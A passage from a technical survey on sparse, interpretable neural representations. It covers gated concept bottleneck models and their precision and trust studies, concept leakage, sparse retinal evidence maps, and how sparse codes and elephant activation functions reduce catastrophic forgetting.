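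| Concept scores | Gate | Accuracy | Sparsity | Precision | Binary accuracy | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | L1 | 68.8% | 97.4% | 17.5% | 88.2% | 0.37 |
| CLIP | L0 | 83.2% | 83.7% | 15.3% | 78.5% | 0.33 |
| CLIP | Bernoulli | 76.4% | 95.6% | 18.2% | 87.1% | 0.38 |
| Trained detector | L1 | 77.3% | 94.1% | 47.4% | 89.6% | 0.67 |
| Trained detector | L0 | 80.0% | 84.3% | 33.9% | 84.8% | 0.56 |
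| Trained detector | Bernoulli | 77.5% | 96.6% | 53.8% | 90.2% | 0.72 |

The most accurate model had the least precise concepts. It switched on about 51 attributes per bird, of which roughly eight were right. For a photograph of a cactus wren, an L0 gate on CLIP scores chose 27 concepts, two of them right, while a Bernoulli gate on the trained detector chose 12, six of them right. Such differences mostly don't show up in binary accuracy, where the L1 gate on CLIP scores is only two points below the best model despite having a third of its precision.

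About one attribute in ten is present in a typical bird photograph, so choosing at random would give a precision of about 10%. The CLIP-based gates were not far above that. On SUN, which includes some non-visual attributes such as "stressful", the trained detector with a Bernoulli gate again had the highest precision, at only 34.5%, while the CLIP-based gates reached 10–15%.

The most informative comparison is with a plain concept bottleneck model that has a trained detector but no gate. It counts a concept as present if its score exceeds a fixed threshold. At a threshold of 0.7, it had almost the same sparsity as the best gated model (96.8%). Its precision was 23 points higher than the gated model's, at 76.7%, but its accuracy was about 31 points lower, at 46.9%. Some of the concepts the gated model chose were useful for classification but absent from the picture.

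The gated model has higher Clarity in this comparison. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 gave the plain model its best Clarity, 0.63, with 65.3% precision and 61.7% accuracy. But the plain model is the better choice for someone who mainly wants the listed concepts to be true. Keeping a fixed number of concepts also involves a trade-off between precision and accuracy. With the trained detector, keeping the top four concepts gave 80% precision and 23% accuracy, while keeping the top 64 gave 38% precision and 71% accuracy.

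Models with sparse links but no gate did worse. Label-Free CBM reached a precision of 16.9%, while Post-Hoc CBM and Sparse-CBM reached about 10%, no better than choosing at random. Panousis and Marcos caution that these methods were designed for much larger lists of concepts, so a fixed list of 312 may put them at a disadvantage.

### What people made of the concepts

Panousis and Marcos also tested whether Clarity matches people's trust. They ran eight models on 100 bird photographs, which gave 800 sets of concepts. Each of 50 participants received 30 of these sets, which showed how much each active concept contributed to the decision, and judged from the concepts alone whether the model had classified the bird correctly. Answers ranged from −2 ("I'm almost sure it's WRONG") to 2 ("I'm almost sure it's RIGHT"), and each model's trust score was the average of its answers.

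Models with a trained detector averaged 0.79, and those with CLIP scores averaged −0.03. Across the eight models, trust correlated with Clarity (0.97), precision (0.94) and sparsity (0.63). Its correlation with accuracy was −0.47, though with so few models this could be chance.

The study supports the view that people distrust explanations full of wrong concepts. It gives much weaker evidence that Clarity tracks trust better than precision does, since eight models are too few to distinguish a correlation of 0.97 from one of 0.94. The models also form two groups that differ widely in both trust and Clarity, and any measure that separates those groups will correlate highly with trust. The paper reports how much people trusted the models but not how often people's judgements were right. If people trust the most accurate models least, the explanations may be leading them to reject correct answers.

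In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested whether concepts help people decide. Across two studies, 705 participants either sorted legitimate emails from fraudulent ones or told apart two species of sparrow. Each model used only six concepts, such as "time pressure" for emails, and was right on eight of the ten items each person saw.

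For emails, people working alone were 76% accurate. Seeing the model's answer raised this to 81%, and seeing its concepts as well raised it to 83%, but the difference between 81% and 83% was not significant. The concepts helped more when the model was wrong. In those cases, people who saw them were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the answer. Across both studies, Bogani and colleagues conclude that adding concepts to the answer helps only when the task seems difficult, the concepts are easy to identify and people change them to see what happens.

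### Leakage

Researchers call it leakage when a concept's score or switch carries information beyond the concept itself. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, distinguishes two forms. A score for "red bill" may reveal more about another concept, or more about the class, than knowing whether the bill is really red would. In symbols, where $I$ is mutual information (how much one variable tells you about another), the second form is

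$$I(\hat C_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y),$$

with $\hat C_i$ for the model's version of concept $i$, $C_i$ for the truth and $Y$ for the class.

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses a more practical definition, which is how far a model's accuracy exceeds the best possible accuracy from the true concepts. Suppose two equally common species share every concept on the list. Using only the true concepts, nobody could tell the species apart with more than 50% accuracy. A model that reaches 90% must be getting the extra 40 percentage points from other information.

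Ordinary concept scores can leak extra information through their exact values. A model might give "red bill" a score of 0.91 for one species and 0.94 for another, and the classifier can use the difference to tell the species apart. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points out that training requires each unit to predict its concept but doesn't stop the unit from encoding other things. One remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1.

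Rounding doesn't solve the problem for a gate, because the pattern of switches can encode the class. Eight switches have 256 patterns, enough to give each of 200 bird species its own, whatever the concepts are called. Panousis and Marcos reasonably treat low precision as a measurable sign of this problem, but high precision doesn't rule it out. If a bird has 30 true attributes, a gate can select a different few of them for each species. Every listed concept would then be true, but the selection would depend on a classification the gate had already made.

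### Remedies and their limits

Training the concept detector on annotations helped most in the Clarity study, but nearly half the concepts in the best gated model were still wrong. This training requires the manual labelling that CLIP was meant to avoid. Panousis and Marcos suggest also penalising wrong concepts while the gate trains, but they haven't tried it.

*Coarse-to-Fine Concept Bottleneck Models* restricts the choice instead. One gate uses the whole image to select broad concepts, such as the name of a species. A second gate works on 16 patches of the image and can select only attributes that belong to those broad concepts. This raised the Jaccard index on the bird photographs from 9.5% to 17.6%, which is still a poor match. The improvement looks far larger in binary accuracy, which rose from 36% to 81%. The restriction may also encourage the model to infer attributes from the species,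 for example listing a red bill because the selected species normally has one.

To check whether a concept's score depends on the part of the picture where the concept appears, *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) blanks out that region and measures how far the score falls. If the score barely changes, it must depend on something else, perhaps the rest of the bird. However, someone has to mark the regions, and the test doesn't apply to concepts with no definite location, such as "stressful".

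Measuring leakage directly can also mislead. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four kinds of concept bottleneck model in a single training run. One of them, ECBM, had almost no leakage, scoring 0.0017 on a measure of extra information about the class, compared with 0.0523 for the standard design. But its concepts leak so little because ECBM predicts the class from the image rather than from the concepts.

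Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to remove all leakage is a mistake because lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. If a list for animals leaves out "scales", a model that uses only the listed concepts may be unable to identify reptiles. The model then needs extra information to be accurate, which is harmless if it still responds properly when a user corrects a concept. Correcting concepts in a leaky model can make its answers worse, so Espinosa Zarlenga proposes training the model to classify well when all its concepts have their true values. But this training doesn't tell the user what the extra information is, so the listed concepts are still only part of the explanation.

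### Gates on features that already have a meaning

Wrong concepts are less of a problem when the inputs are already meaningful. *Intrinsic User-Centric Interpretability through Global Mixture of Experts* (Swamy, Montariol and colleagues, 2025) applies a gate to features such as the number of times a student clicked on a video. These are recorded facts, so the gate can't select one that is absent. The model, InterpretCC, computes $f(M(x))$, where one network produces the mask $M$ and a second network $f$ predicts from the remaining features. Another version of InterpretCC switches whole groups of features on or off and gives each group its own network.

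The first version used about 10% of the 45 features to predict whether students would pass an online course. On one course, its balanced accuracy, which weights passes and failures equally, was 90.8%, compared with 82.8% for an ordinary network. On a breast cancer dataset, the gate kept 40% of the features and accuracy fell from 89.7% to 78.2%. Gating groups of features instead of individual ones raised accuracy to 94.9%.

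Swamy and colleagues showed 56 teachers explanations of the predictions for four students. The teachers rated four models from 1 to 5 on usefulness, trustworthiness, completeness, conciseness and how well the explanation helped them give feedback. InterpretCC's first version averaged 3.78 and its second 3.41. SENN, which explains decisions through concepts it has learned, averaged 3.38, and NAM, which adds up a separate score for every feature, averaged 3.20. SENN did slightly better than InterpretCC on completeness. The differences are modest, and the team acknowledges that the way it presented the explanations may have affected the ratings. The study also measured only the teachers' impressions, so it doesn't show that the teachers understood the model or gave better feedback.

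The choice of features can still leak information. Swamy and colleagues say that InterpretCC can guarantee that the model used only the selected features, but the first network uses all the features to produce the mask. If it kept video clicks for students likely to pass and forum posts for the rest, the second network could predict whether a student passes from which feature it received. The team deliberately left the first network unexplained, arguing that teachers want to know which features mattered rather than why the model selected them.

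### Highlighted patches in retinal images

*Sparse Activations for Interpretable Disease Grading* (Donteu Djoumessi, Ilanchezian and colleagues, 2023) makes locations sparse instead of concepts. Its model detects diabetic retinopathy, which causes small lesions in the retina. It computes the evidence for each class separately in overlapping patches of 33 by 33 pixels, which gives an evidence map for each class. An L1 penalty during training encourages sparse maps. A class's score is the average of its map, so the map shows exactly how much each patch contributed, and no separate gate can pass on hidden information.

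An ophthalmologist marked the lesions in 15 test images. Of the patches that the sparse model treated as evidence of disease, 79% contained a marked lesion, compared with 22% for the same model without the penalty. When the researchers showed her the remaining patches, she decided that almost all probably contained lesions she had missed. That judgement is less reliable than the original marks, because she knew the model had highlighted those patches. The check also doesn't test whether the model distinguishes one kind of lesion from another.

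Sparsity lowered accuracy only slightly, from 93.6% to 92.8%, in detecting disease that needs referral. But when grading severity, the sparse model never identified a severe case and labelled 95% of them moderate. This hardly changed overall accuracy because severe cases are rare. Severe disease produces larger lesions, which small patches and a sparse map may not capture.

In *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025) repeated the check with three ophthalmologists and 65 images of mild and moderate disease. This time, 96% of the highlighted regions contained a marked lesion. On five other collections with lesion annotations, the figure ranged from 66% to 97%.

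They also tested whether the highlights help doctors. Six ophthalmologists judged whether images showed any sign of the disease, including mild cases that are hard to spot. The team chose the images so that the model would be right on 75% of them. The doctors were 61% accurate alone, 76% with the model's answer and confidence, and 79% when they also saw boxes around the suspicious regions. The final three-point gain is too small to show that the boxes improved accuracy, but they reduced the average decision time from 15.9 seconds to 11.7. Three of the six doctors were authors of the study and had marked the lesions for it, so a test with independent doctors would be more convincing.

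## Why sparse codes protect a linear classifier better than a deep network

Whether a sparse layer reduces forgetting depends heavily on what else is training. Bricken and colleagues' memory layer resisted forgetting when the extractor was frozen but failed when they trained the extractor too. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Forgetting with Elephant Activation Functions* (Lan, Vasan and Mahmood, 2025) gives a mathematical reason for such differences. A sparse code protects the weights of a linear classifier that takes it as input, but the weights that produce the code are protected only under a further condition, which some sparse codes don't meet.

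### French's proposal

The idea that sparse codes reduce forgetting goes back to French's *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks* (1991). French argued that forgetting results directly from overlap between the hidden codes of different inputs. A look-up table has no overlap, so it forgets nothing when new entries arrive, but it can't generalise. A network that spreads every input over all its units generalises well but forgets badly. French therefore wanted codes between these two extremes.

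He measured overlap by taking the smaller of two inputs' activations at each unit and averaging across units. The codes (0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0, 1, 0.2) have an overlap of (0.2 + 0 + 0.9 + 0.1)/4 = 0.3. To reduce overlap, he added a step called activation sharpening. On each pass, the most active units move a fifth of the way towards 1 and the others a fifth of the way towards 0, so 0.6 becomes 0.68 and 0.4 becomes 0.32. The network then adjusts the weights into the hidden layer to match the sharpened activations.

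French trained a network with eight hidden units on 11 associations, taught it one more, and counted the training cycles it needed to relearn an old one. The ordinary network needed 330 cycles on average. Sharpening one unit cut this to 81 and sharpening two cut it to 53, but with three it rose to 175 and with four to 326. French suggested sharpening the smallest number of units that gives every input its own combination. There are eight ways to choose one unit from eight and 28 ways to choose two, so 11 associations require sharpening two units, which is also the number that worked best.

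He expected sharpening to reduce the ability to generalise somewhat, and wrote that "you can't have it both ways". The experiment measured only relearning, so it did not test this prediction.

### What one training step does to other inputs

Lan and colleagues make the link between overlap and forgetting precise. Let $y_w(x)$ be one output of a network, such as the score for "frog", and let $w$ stand for all its trainable weights. Training on an example $x_t$ with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weights by

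$$\Delta w = -\eta\, L'(x_t)\, \nabla y_w(x_t),$$

where $L'(x_t)$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output, and $\nabla y_w(x_t)$ lists how strongly each weight affects that output. For a small step, the output for any other input $x$ changes by $\nabla y_w(x) \cdot \Delta w$, so

$$y_{w+\Delta w}(x) - y_w(x) \approx -\eta\, L'(x_t)\; \nabla y_w(x)\cdot\nabla y_w(x_t) .$$

Only the last product, called the neural tangent kernel, depends on $x$. It is large when the network's outputs for the two inputs depend on the same weights in the same way.

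Lan and colleagues want this product to have two properties. Error correction requires it to be non-zero when $x = x_t$, since otherwise the step wouldn't fix the mistake. Mild forgetting requires it to be close to zero when $x is unlike x_t$. They allow it to be non-zero for other inputs that resemble $x_t$, because otherwise training on one frog would teach the network nothing about other frogs.

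### A fixed code and a linear classifier

Suppose the extractor and the sparse layer are both fixed, and only the classifier learns. If $\varphi(x)$ is the sparse code and $v$ holds the weights to one class, then $y = v\cdot\varphi(x)$ and the gradient is the code itself. The change becomes

$$-\eta\, L'(x_t)\; \varphi(x)\cdot\varphi(x_t),$$

and here the formula is exact, because the output is linear in $v$.

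If $x_t$ has the code (1, 1, 0, 0) and the classifier outputs 0 where the target is 1, the derivative of the squared error with respect to the output is −2. A step with a learning rate of 0.1 then raises each of the first two weights by 0.2 and the output for $x_t$ by 0.4. The same step raises the output by 0.2 for a picture with the code (0, 1, 1, 0), which shares one active unit with $x_t$, and doesn't change it for a picture with the code (0, 0, 1, 1), which shares none.

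If two codes each have $k$ active units chosen at random from $r$, each active unit in the first has a $k/r$ chance of being active in the second, so the codes share $k^2/r$ active units on average. For $k = 10$ and $r = 1{,}000$, that is 0.1 units. If activations are 0 or 1, training the linear classifier on one picture changes an unrelated picture's score, on average, by 1% as much as it changes the training picture's score. If half the units were active, it would change by 50% as much.

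Ahmad and Scheinkman (2019), in *How Can We Be So Dense?*, count the possible codes to get the whole distribution. The probability of sharing exactly $b$ units is

$$P(b) = \binom{k}{b}\binom{r-k}{k-b}\bigg/\binom{r}{k} .$$

With 10 active units out of 1,000, about 90% of random pairs share none and only 0.4% share two or more.

Real codes are likely to overlap more than these figures suggest, because, as Ahmad and Scheinkman warn, the figures assume uniformly random codes. Two photographs of frogs on grass, for example, may share most of their active units. Overlap also grows when some units are active more often than others. If unit $i$ is active for a share $p_i$ of pictures, two pictures drawn independently share $\sum_i p_i^2$ active units on average. That is 0.1 when all 1,000 units are active equally often, but about 5 when five units are always active and the rest share the other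 five places. This is why "greedy" units were so damaging in the memory layer. Ahmad and Scheinkman make such units less likely by boosting the chances of selecting units that have recently been active less often than the target rate.

The FlyModel's code is fixed and random, so it comes close to the ideal case, which helps to explain why it forgot so little.

### Silent units that can still learn

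The argument needs another term when the hidden layer learns as well. Let $h$ be the embedding, which is still fixed, and let

$$y = \sum_i v_i\, \sigma(a_i), \qquad a_i = w_i\cdot h + b_i,$$

where $\sigma$ is the activation function. Lan and colleagues show that the product of the gradients is now

$$\sum_i \sigma(a_i)\,\sigma(a_i^t) \;+\; (h\cdot h_t + 1)\sum_i v_i^2\, \sigma'(a_i)\,\sigma'(a_i^t),$$

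where $h_t$ and $a_i^t$ belong to the training example and $\sigma'$ is the slope of the activation function. (The lemma in the paper prints the sum of the $v_i^2$ as a separate factor, but the proof contains the form given here.)

The first sum comes from changes to the classifier's weights and is zero when the codes don't overlap. The second comes from changes to the weights and biases that feed the hidden units. It depends on the units' slopes, so a unit that outputs zero can still contribute to it.

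The tanh function, which maps any number to between −1 and 1, has this problem. At a raw value of 0, its output is 0 and its slope is 1, its maximum. At a raw value of 1, its output is 0.76 and its slope is 0.42. Suppose a network has one tanh unit with an outgoing weight of 1, and the unit's raw value is 0 for the old input and 1 for the training example. The product of the two outputs is 0, but the product of the two slopes is 0.42. If training raises the unit's bias by 0.1, its output for the old input rises from 0 to almost 0.1.

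Making a Tanh code sparser could even increase this kind of interference. If 10 units out of 1,000 are strongly active and the rest are near zero, then 990 units are at their most sensitive. French probably avoided this problem because the usual activation function at the time, the sigmoid, has a slope of $\sigma(1-\sigma)$. A sigmoid unit has a slope of about 0.05 when its output is 0.05, compared with 0.25 when its output is 0.5, so sharpening lowered the slopes along with the outputs.

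### Why Top-K passes the test, within limits

Lan and colleagues don't apply their formula to Top-K, but the result follows easily. As Ahmad and Scheinkman note, training treats a Top-K layer as having a slope of 1 for the winners and 0 for every other unit. A silent unit's output stays at zero after a tiny change in its raw value, because the unit still ranks below the winners. Both sums therefore run only over units that win for both inputs:

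$$\sum_{i\ \text{wins for both}} \left[\, a_i a_i^t + (h\cdot h_t + 1)\,v_i^2 \,\right].$$

If the two inputs share no winners, a small training step on one does not change the other's output. The memory layer complicates this slightly because it subtracts the next-largest value from every winner, which involves at most one more unit per input.

The formula also explains why classifier biases did damage in the memory layer, because a bias adds 1 to the product of the gradients no matter how little the codes overlap.

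The protection holds only while the same units win. Suppose $k = 2$ and an old picture gives four units raw values of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.20. Training on a new picture that activates the third unit also changes that unit's raw value for the old picture. If the value rises from 0.69 to 0.71, the third unit replaces the second, and the old picture's score jumps by an amount that can't be predicted from the slopes.

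In *Replay in the Silent Degrees of Freedom*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) prove that changing the weights that lead out of silent units in a Top-K network never alters the code for the current input. They also prove that changing the weights that lead into silent units leaves the code unchanged only if none of those units rises into the top K. They applied these results to a network that rehearsed old handwritten digits while learning new ones, limiting each rehearsal update in the hidden layers to connections that start or end at a silent unit. With this restriction, an update changed 0.30% of current predictions instead of 4.39%, and final accuracy rose from 85.4% to 88.0%.

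However, a second rule helped more. It barred units that had just fired from the next competition, which forced the network to use more of its units. With that rule in place, accuracy was 91.6% with the earlier restriction and 91.5% without it. Preventing interference at each step was therefore not the main reason the network retained what it had learned about the digits.

### What changes when the extractor learns

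All of this assumes that the embedding of a given picture never changes. If the extractor's weights $\theta$ also learn, the product of the gradients gains a third term,

$$\nabla_\theta\, y(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta\, y(x_t), \qquad \nabla_\theta\, y(x) = J(x)^\top \sum_{i\ \text{wins for}\ x} v_i w_i ,$$

where $J(x)$ describes how the embedding responds to each extractor weight. The two inputs no longer need a winner in common. Training sends a signal back from whichever units won for $x_t$, and that signal changes extractor weights on which the winners for $x$ also depend.

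Training on one input can change the output for another even when their sparse codes don't overlap. Suppose a small network's extractor multiplies its whole input by a single trainable number $s$, which starts at 1. The sparse layer keeps one of two units active. The first unit reads the first coordinate, the second reads the second, and both have a weight of 1 to the output. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) then activate different units, so their codes don't overlap. But if training on (0, 1) raises $s$ by 0.1, the output for (1, 0) also rises by 0.1. In an image network, an edge filter used for both frogs and trucks is shared in the same way as $s$.

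A shift in the embedding can also change which units are active. Faber, Filus and Pawela (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Induce Local Geometry for Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, show that a Top-K code changes linearly with the embedding only while the set of active units stays the same. Once that set changes, old knowledge can remain in the classifier's weights but be attached to units that the old pictures no longer activate. This fits Bricken and colleagues' own explanation of why joint training failed.

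Inside a trained extractor, the relation between overlap and forgetting is also less direct than French proposed. In *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026) built artificial data from known features and tracked the direction that a small encoder gave each feature as new tasks arrived. When each input contained fewer features, the encoder stored them in directions that overlapped more, as superposition predicts. The overlap mainly harmed features that the encoder represented weakly, with short vectors, while strongly represented features often survived it. Because the encoder was also retrained on old examples, and the team inferred the pattern by fitting a flexible equation to the measurements, the pattern is better treated as a hypothesis about larger networks than as a result for them.

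Sparsity can still help a deep network if it limits which weights change throughout the network. *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* (Chu, Pai and Ma, 2026) compares a dense language model with a mixture-of-experts model, in which each MLP consists of 24 smaller ones and a router picks three for each token. After further training on books, mathematics, code or German, both models had learned the new material about equally well, but the dense model's loss on its original training text had risen 21% more than the mixture of experts' loss. A design that also routed the attention blocks forgot 3% less than the mixture of experts. The comparison doesn't isolate sparsity, because the routers in the sparse models were frozen while every weight in the dense model was updated. Freezing the routers may itself have reduced forgetting, since it removes one way for old text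 to be sent to different experts.

Another option is to choose directly which weights to update. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) describes a method that updates only a few slots in a language model's memory layers. The model learned new facts and lost much less of its other abilities than with full fine-tuning or LoRA. Replacing the AdamW optimiser with plain gradient descent reduced forgetting further, as it did in Bricken and colleagues' memory layer. A follow-up, *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026), found that the balance between learning and forgetting depended on the task and on how the method scored the slots.

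### Elephant functions

Lan and colleagues' own remedy is an activation function whose output and slope are both close to zero for most raw values. They call it the elephant function, after its shape and the saying that an elephant never forgets:

$$\text{Elephant}(a) = \frac{H}{1 + |a/c|^d} .$$

The elephant function is a bump centred on zero, with height $H$, width $c$ and sides whose steepness is set by $d$. With $H = 1$, $c = 0.2$ and $d = 4$, the output is 1 at a raw value of 0, 0.5 at 0.2, 0.06 at 0.4 and 0.002 at 1. By the paper's definition of sparsity, the elephant function has both sparse outputs and sparse slopes. Tanh and the sigmoid have sparse slopes but not sparse outputs, and ReLU is only half sparse in both.

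By a theorem for the limit in which the sides become vertical, if the raw value of every unit differs by more than $2c$ between two inputs, no unit is on for both and the product of the gradients is exactly zero. This condition is strict because it must hold for every unit. The limit is also impractical, because a box with vertical sides has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so the hidden layer could hardly learn. Lan and colleagues use $d = 4$ or 8, usually normalise the raw values first, and start the units with evenly spaced biases so that different units respond to different ranges.

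Unlike Top-K, the function works on each unit separately, so the number of active units can vary. It also makes a unit respond to a narrow band of raw values rather than to the largest ones. A unit could then be active for a moderate amount of stripes but inactive for a very stripy zebra, which would make it hard to name. The experiments measure performance and interference, but not what individual units represent.

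### Learning from data that arrive in order

In the simplest experiment, a network with 1,000 hidden units was trained to fit one full wave of a sine curve from 200 points. It saw each point once, from left to right. Afterward, the mean squared error over the whole curve was 0.47 with ReLU, 0.45 with Tanh and 0.008 with the elephant function. A network that always output zero would have an error of 0.5, so the ReLU and Tanh networks had retained almost nothing useful.

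The most relevant baseline is a network trained with a penalty that makes its outputs sparse. Its error was 0.41, only slightly lower than the other baselines', which supports the claim that sparse outputs aren't enough when the hidden layer learns. In a second test, the team trained networks on the curve normally, then changed the target at a single point from −1 to −1.5. The ReLU network's curve shifted everywhere, while the elephant network's changed mainly near that point.

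For classification, Lan and colleagues trained on pairs of classes in a single pass, without stored examples or any signal that the classes had changed. They took the figures for SDMLP, the memory layer, and the FlyModel from Bricken and colleagues. These are final accuracies with 10,000 hidden units.

| Method | Digits, from pixels | CIFAR-10, from pixels | CIFAR-10, frozen extractor | CIFAR-100, frozen extractor |
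|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.621 | 0.173 | 0.697 | 0.425 |
| Elephant | 0.802 | 0.239 | 0.755 | 0.449 |
| SDMLP | 0.53 | – | 0.77 | 0.43 |
| FlyModel | 0.91 | – | 0.82 | 0.58 |

The elephant function improved on ReLU in every column, but the FlyModel, whose hidden layer doesn't learn, did better in every column that reports a result for it. The comparison isn't quite even, because the FlyModel needs information about when the classes change, and SDMLP made hundreds or thousands of passes through the data.

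The number of training passes matters a lot. An ordinary ReLU layer on frozen CIFAR-10 embeddings reached 0.70 here after one pass, while Bricken and colleagues reported 0.21 after deliberately long training. A user who can stop training early therefore has less to gain from a sparse layer than their results suggest.

A small convolutional network with one convolution layer reached an accuracy of 0.85 on the digits with the elephant function, but adding layers lowered the accuracy. ConvMixer, the architecture that Bricken and colleagues used as their frozen extractor, scored about 0.10 on both digits and CIFAR-10 when Lan and colleagues trained it from scratch on the sequence of classes. This is no better than guessing, and changing the activation function made no difference. The gap between the pixel and embedding columns therefore reflects the better features of a pretrained extractor as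 well as interference.

### Reinforcement learning with little memory

Forgetting also occurs within a single task in reinforcement learning, where an agent's network learns by trial and error to estimate how much future reward each action will bring. As the agent's behaviour changes, it encounters different situations and can forget how to handle earlier ones. The usual defence is a replay buffer, which stores past experience and mixes it into training.

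Lan and colleagues tested whether the elephant function can replace some of that memory. They trained DQN, a standard algorithm of this kind, on four small control tasks and games with buffers of 32 to 10,000 experiences. The baselines were ReLU, Tanh and three functions designed to produce sparse codes: Maxout, local winner-take-all and fuzzy tiling. As the buffer shrank, performance stayed high with the elephant function and dropped sharply with all five others. *Elephant Neural Networks* (Lan and Mahmood, 2023), an earlier version of the work, reports that an elephant network with a buffer of 32 matched a ReLU network with a buffer of 10,000 on three of the four tasks. Each update also uses 32 experiences, so a buffer that small provides almost no replay of the past.

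With a normal buffer of a million experiences, the results on ten Atari games were more mixed. Under DQN, the elephant function had a higher average score than ReLU in eight games, tied in one and had a lower score in one. In Frostbite, for example, it scored 6,001 and ReLU 3,074. Under Rainbow, a stronger algorithm, it scored higher than ReLU in five games and lower in five. Its score in Phoenix was four times ReLU's, which probably accounts for much of its lead in the combined score.

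In these Atari networks, only the last hidden layer used the elephant function, while the convolutional extractor below it kept ReLU and continued to learn. The gradients of different DQN training examples still stayed nearly perpendicular throughout training, whereas with ReLU some examples had clearly related gradients. So a learning extractor doesn't always cause strong interference. One likely reason is that an elephant unit passes a signal back to the extractor only when its raw value lies on one of the bump's sloping sides, whereas a winning Top-K unit always does. Most elephant units therefore change the extractor very little.

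The advantage didn't carry over to every algorithm. With soft actor-critic, which learns a policy for choosing actions alongside its estimates of reward, the elephant function performed about as well as ReLU on most simulated robot tasks. On a real robot arm, learning was faster with the elephant function than with ReLU when the buffer size was 2,000, but not when it was 200,000. The function's width also needs tuning. The best value was about 0.1 for one Atari game and 1.2 for another, and Lan and colleagues have no principled way to choose it in advance.

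### What shared units are good for

The product $\varphi(x)\cdot\varphi(x_t)$ that lets new learning damage old knowledge also lets the network apply what it has just learned to new cases. Suppose two frog photographs have ten active units each, all with an activation of 1, and share six of them. A classifier update that raises the first photograph's frog score by 1 also raises the second's by 0.6. If they shared no units, the network would have to learn each photograph separately, like French's look-up table. Ideally, codes would overlap strongly within a class and hardly at all between classes.

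That ideal conflicts with the hope that units will represent concepts shared by several classes. Suppose a network trained on zebras is then trained on tigers, and a unit for stripes has an activation of 3 for both. If the network gives a tiger picture a 30% probability of being a zebra, then with cross-entropy and a learning rate of 0.1, one training step on that picture lowers the weight from stripes to zebra by $0.1 \times 0.3 \times 3 = 0.09$. This lowers the zebra score of every equally stripy zebra by $0.09 \times 3 = 0.27$. The FlyModel's partly frozen classifier prevents this, but an ordinary trained classifier doesn't.

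A unit that fires only for zebras would be silent for the tiger, so its weights wouldn't change. Training only to reduce interference therefore favours units that copy a class label, even though a stripes unit could help the network learn about tigers from fewer pictures.

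## Sparse autoencoder features used to limit forgetting

A sparse code can also help limit forgetting without being built into the network. In several 2026 studies, researchers left the network dense and trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on its activations. Some used the SAE to track individual features as the network learned new tasks, and others used it to decide which changes training should resist. These methods are meant for networks whose feature extractor keeps learning, where built-in sparse layers gave the least protection.

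### What happens to a feature during forgetting

In *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026) assume, as dictionary learning does, that an embedding is a sum of feature directions. They call a direction together with its length a feature vector, $\phi_i$. Training on a new task can rotate this vector or change its length.

If the vector rotates towards another feature's vector, the two overlap and become harder to tell apart. If it shrinks, the feature fades. Even if the vector stays as distinct as before, the classifier's weights may still point to where it used to be, which the team calls readout misalignment. To measure how much of the layer a feature has to itself, they use its allocated capacity:

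$$C_i = \frac{(\phi_i\cdot\phi_i)^2}{\sum_j (\phi_i\cdot\phi_j)^2} .$$

Suppose the vectors for stripes and grass both have length 1 and are perpendicular. The capacity of stripes is then 1. If stripes rotates to within 45° of grass, its capacity falls to 1/(1 + 0.5) = 0.67. If it also shrinks to half its length, its capacity falls to 0.33. If it had shrunk without rotating, its capacity would have stayed at 1, and the classifier could have compensated by doubling its weight on stripes.

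Masip and colleagues treat lost capacity as damage that later layers can't repair. This is true when a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. But this example has only two features in two dimensions, so new weights could still separate them exactly.

They worked out which features are at risk in a toy model with known features. The model's output is $\hat y = w\cdot\sum_i f_i\phi_i$, where $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ in the input. With squared error, the average training step on a new task changes the feature vector by

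$$\Delta\phi_i = -\eta\;\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat y - y)\,f_i\right] w .$$

A feature's vector doesn't move if the feature never occurs in the new task, because then $f_i = 0$. Otherwise, the vector moves whenever the feature's strength is correlated with the model's errors, even if the feature is irrelevant to the new task.

The team tested this with 80 features in 20 dimensions and five tasks in sequence. When the tasks shared all their features, performance on earlier tasks fell by 36% if the old features were active but irrelevant to the new tasks, by 33% if they had the opposite meaning, and by 21% if they had the same meaning. In the last case, the vectors had grown longer, so the old weights gave estimates that were too high, but performance barely fell with a newly trained linear classifier. When the tasks shared only some features, performance fell by 26% with the old weights and 12%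 with a new classifier, so more than half of the apparent forgetting was due to the outdated weights.

In a real network, the features are unknown, so the team used a crosscoder to find them. They trained a small vision transformer on five pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, with a separate classifier for each pair, and saved a copy of the network after each pair. A crosscoder is an SAE with one code shared by all the copies and a separate decoder for each, so every unit has five decoder directions, which show how its feature vector changed over time.

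The team followed the five most important features of each pair in four training runs. As the network learned later pairs, the features' vectors became shorter, but their overlap changed little. The team then built a new classifier for each old pair by combining the current decoder directions according to the features' original importance. This would have restored accuracy if misalignment had been the only problem, but it did so only for the first pair and barely helped with the others. The team concludes that fading was the main cause.

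The result depends on the setting, since the vectors shrank less and overlap increased more when a single classifier covered all ten classes. In Wasilewski and colleagues' experiments on artificial data, features that were both weak and overlapping were most fragile soon after the network learned them, which suggests that fading and overlap can make each other worse. Masip and colleagues call their results preliminary because they used one small network and a crosscoder with only 192 units.

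Many of the most important features for the first pair, dogs and trucks, appeared to respond to backgrounds such as asphalt and grass. Preserving the features that a network relies on would therefore also preserve some of the spurious correlations it learned.

### Lost or only unreadable

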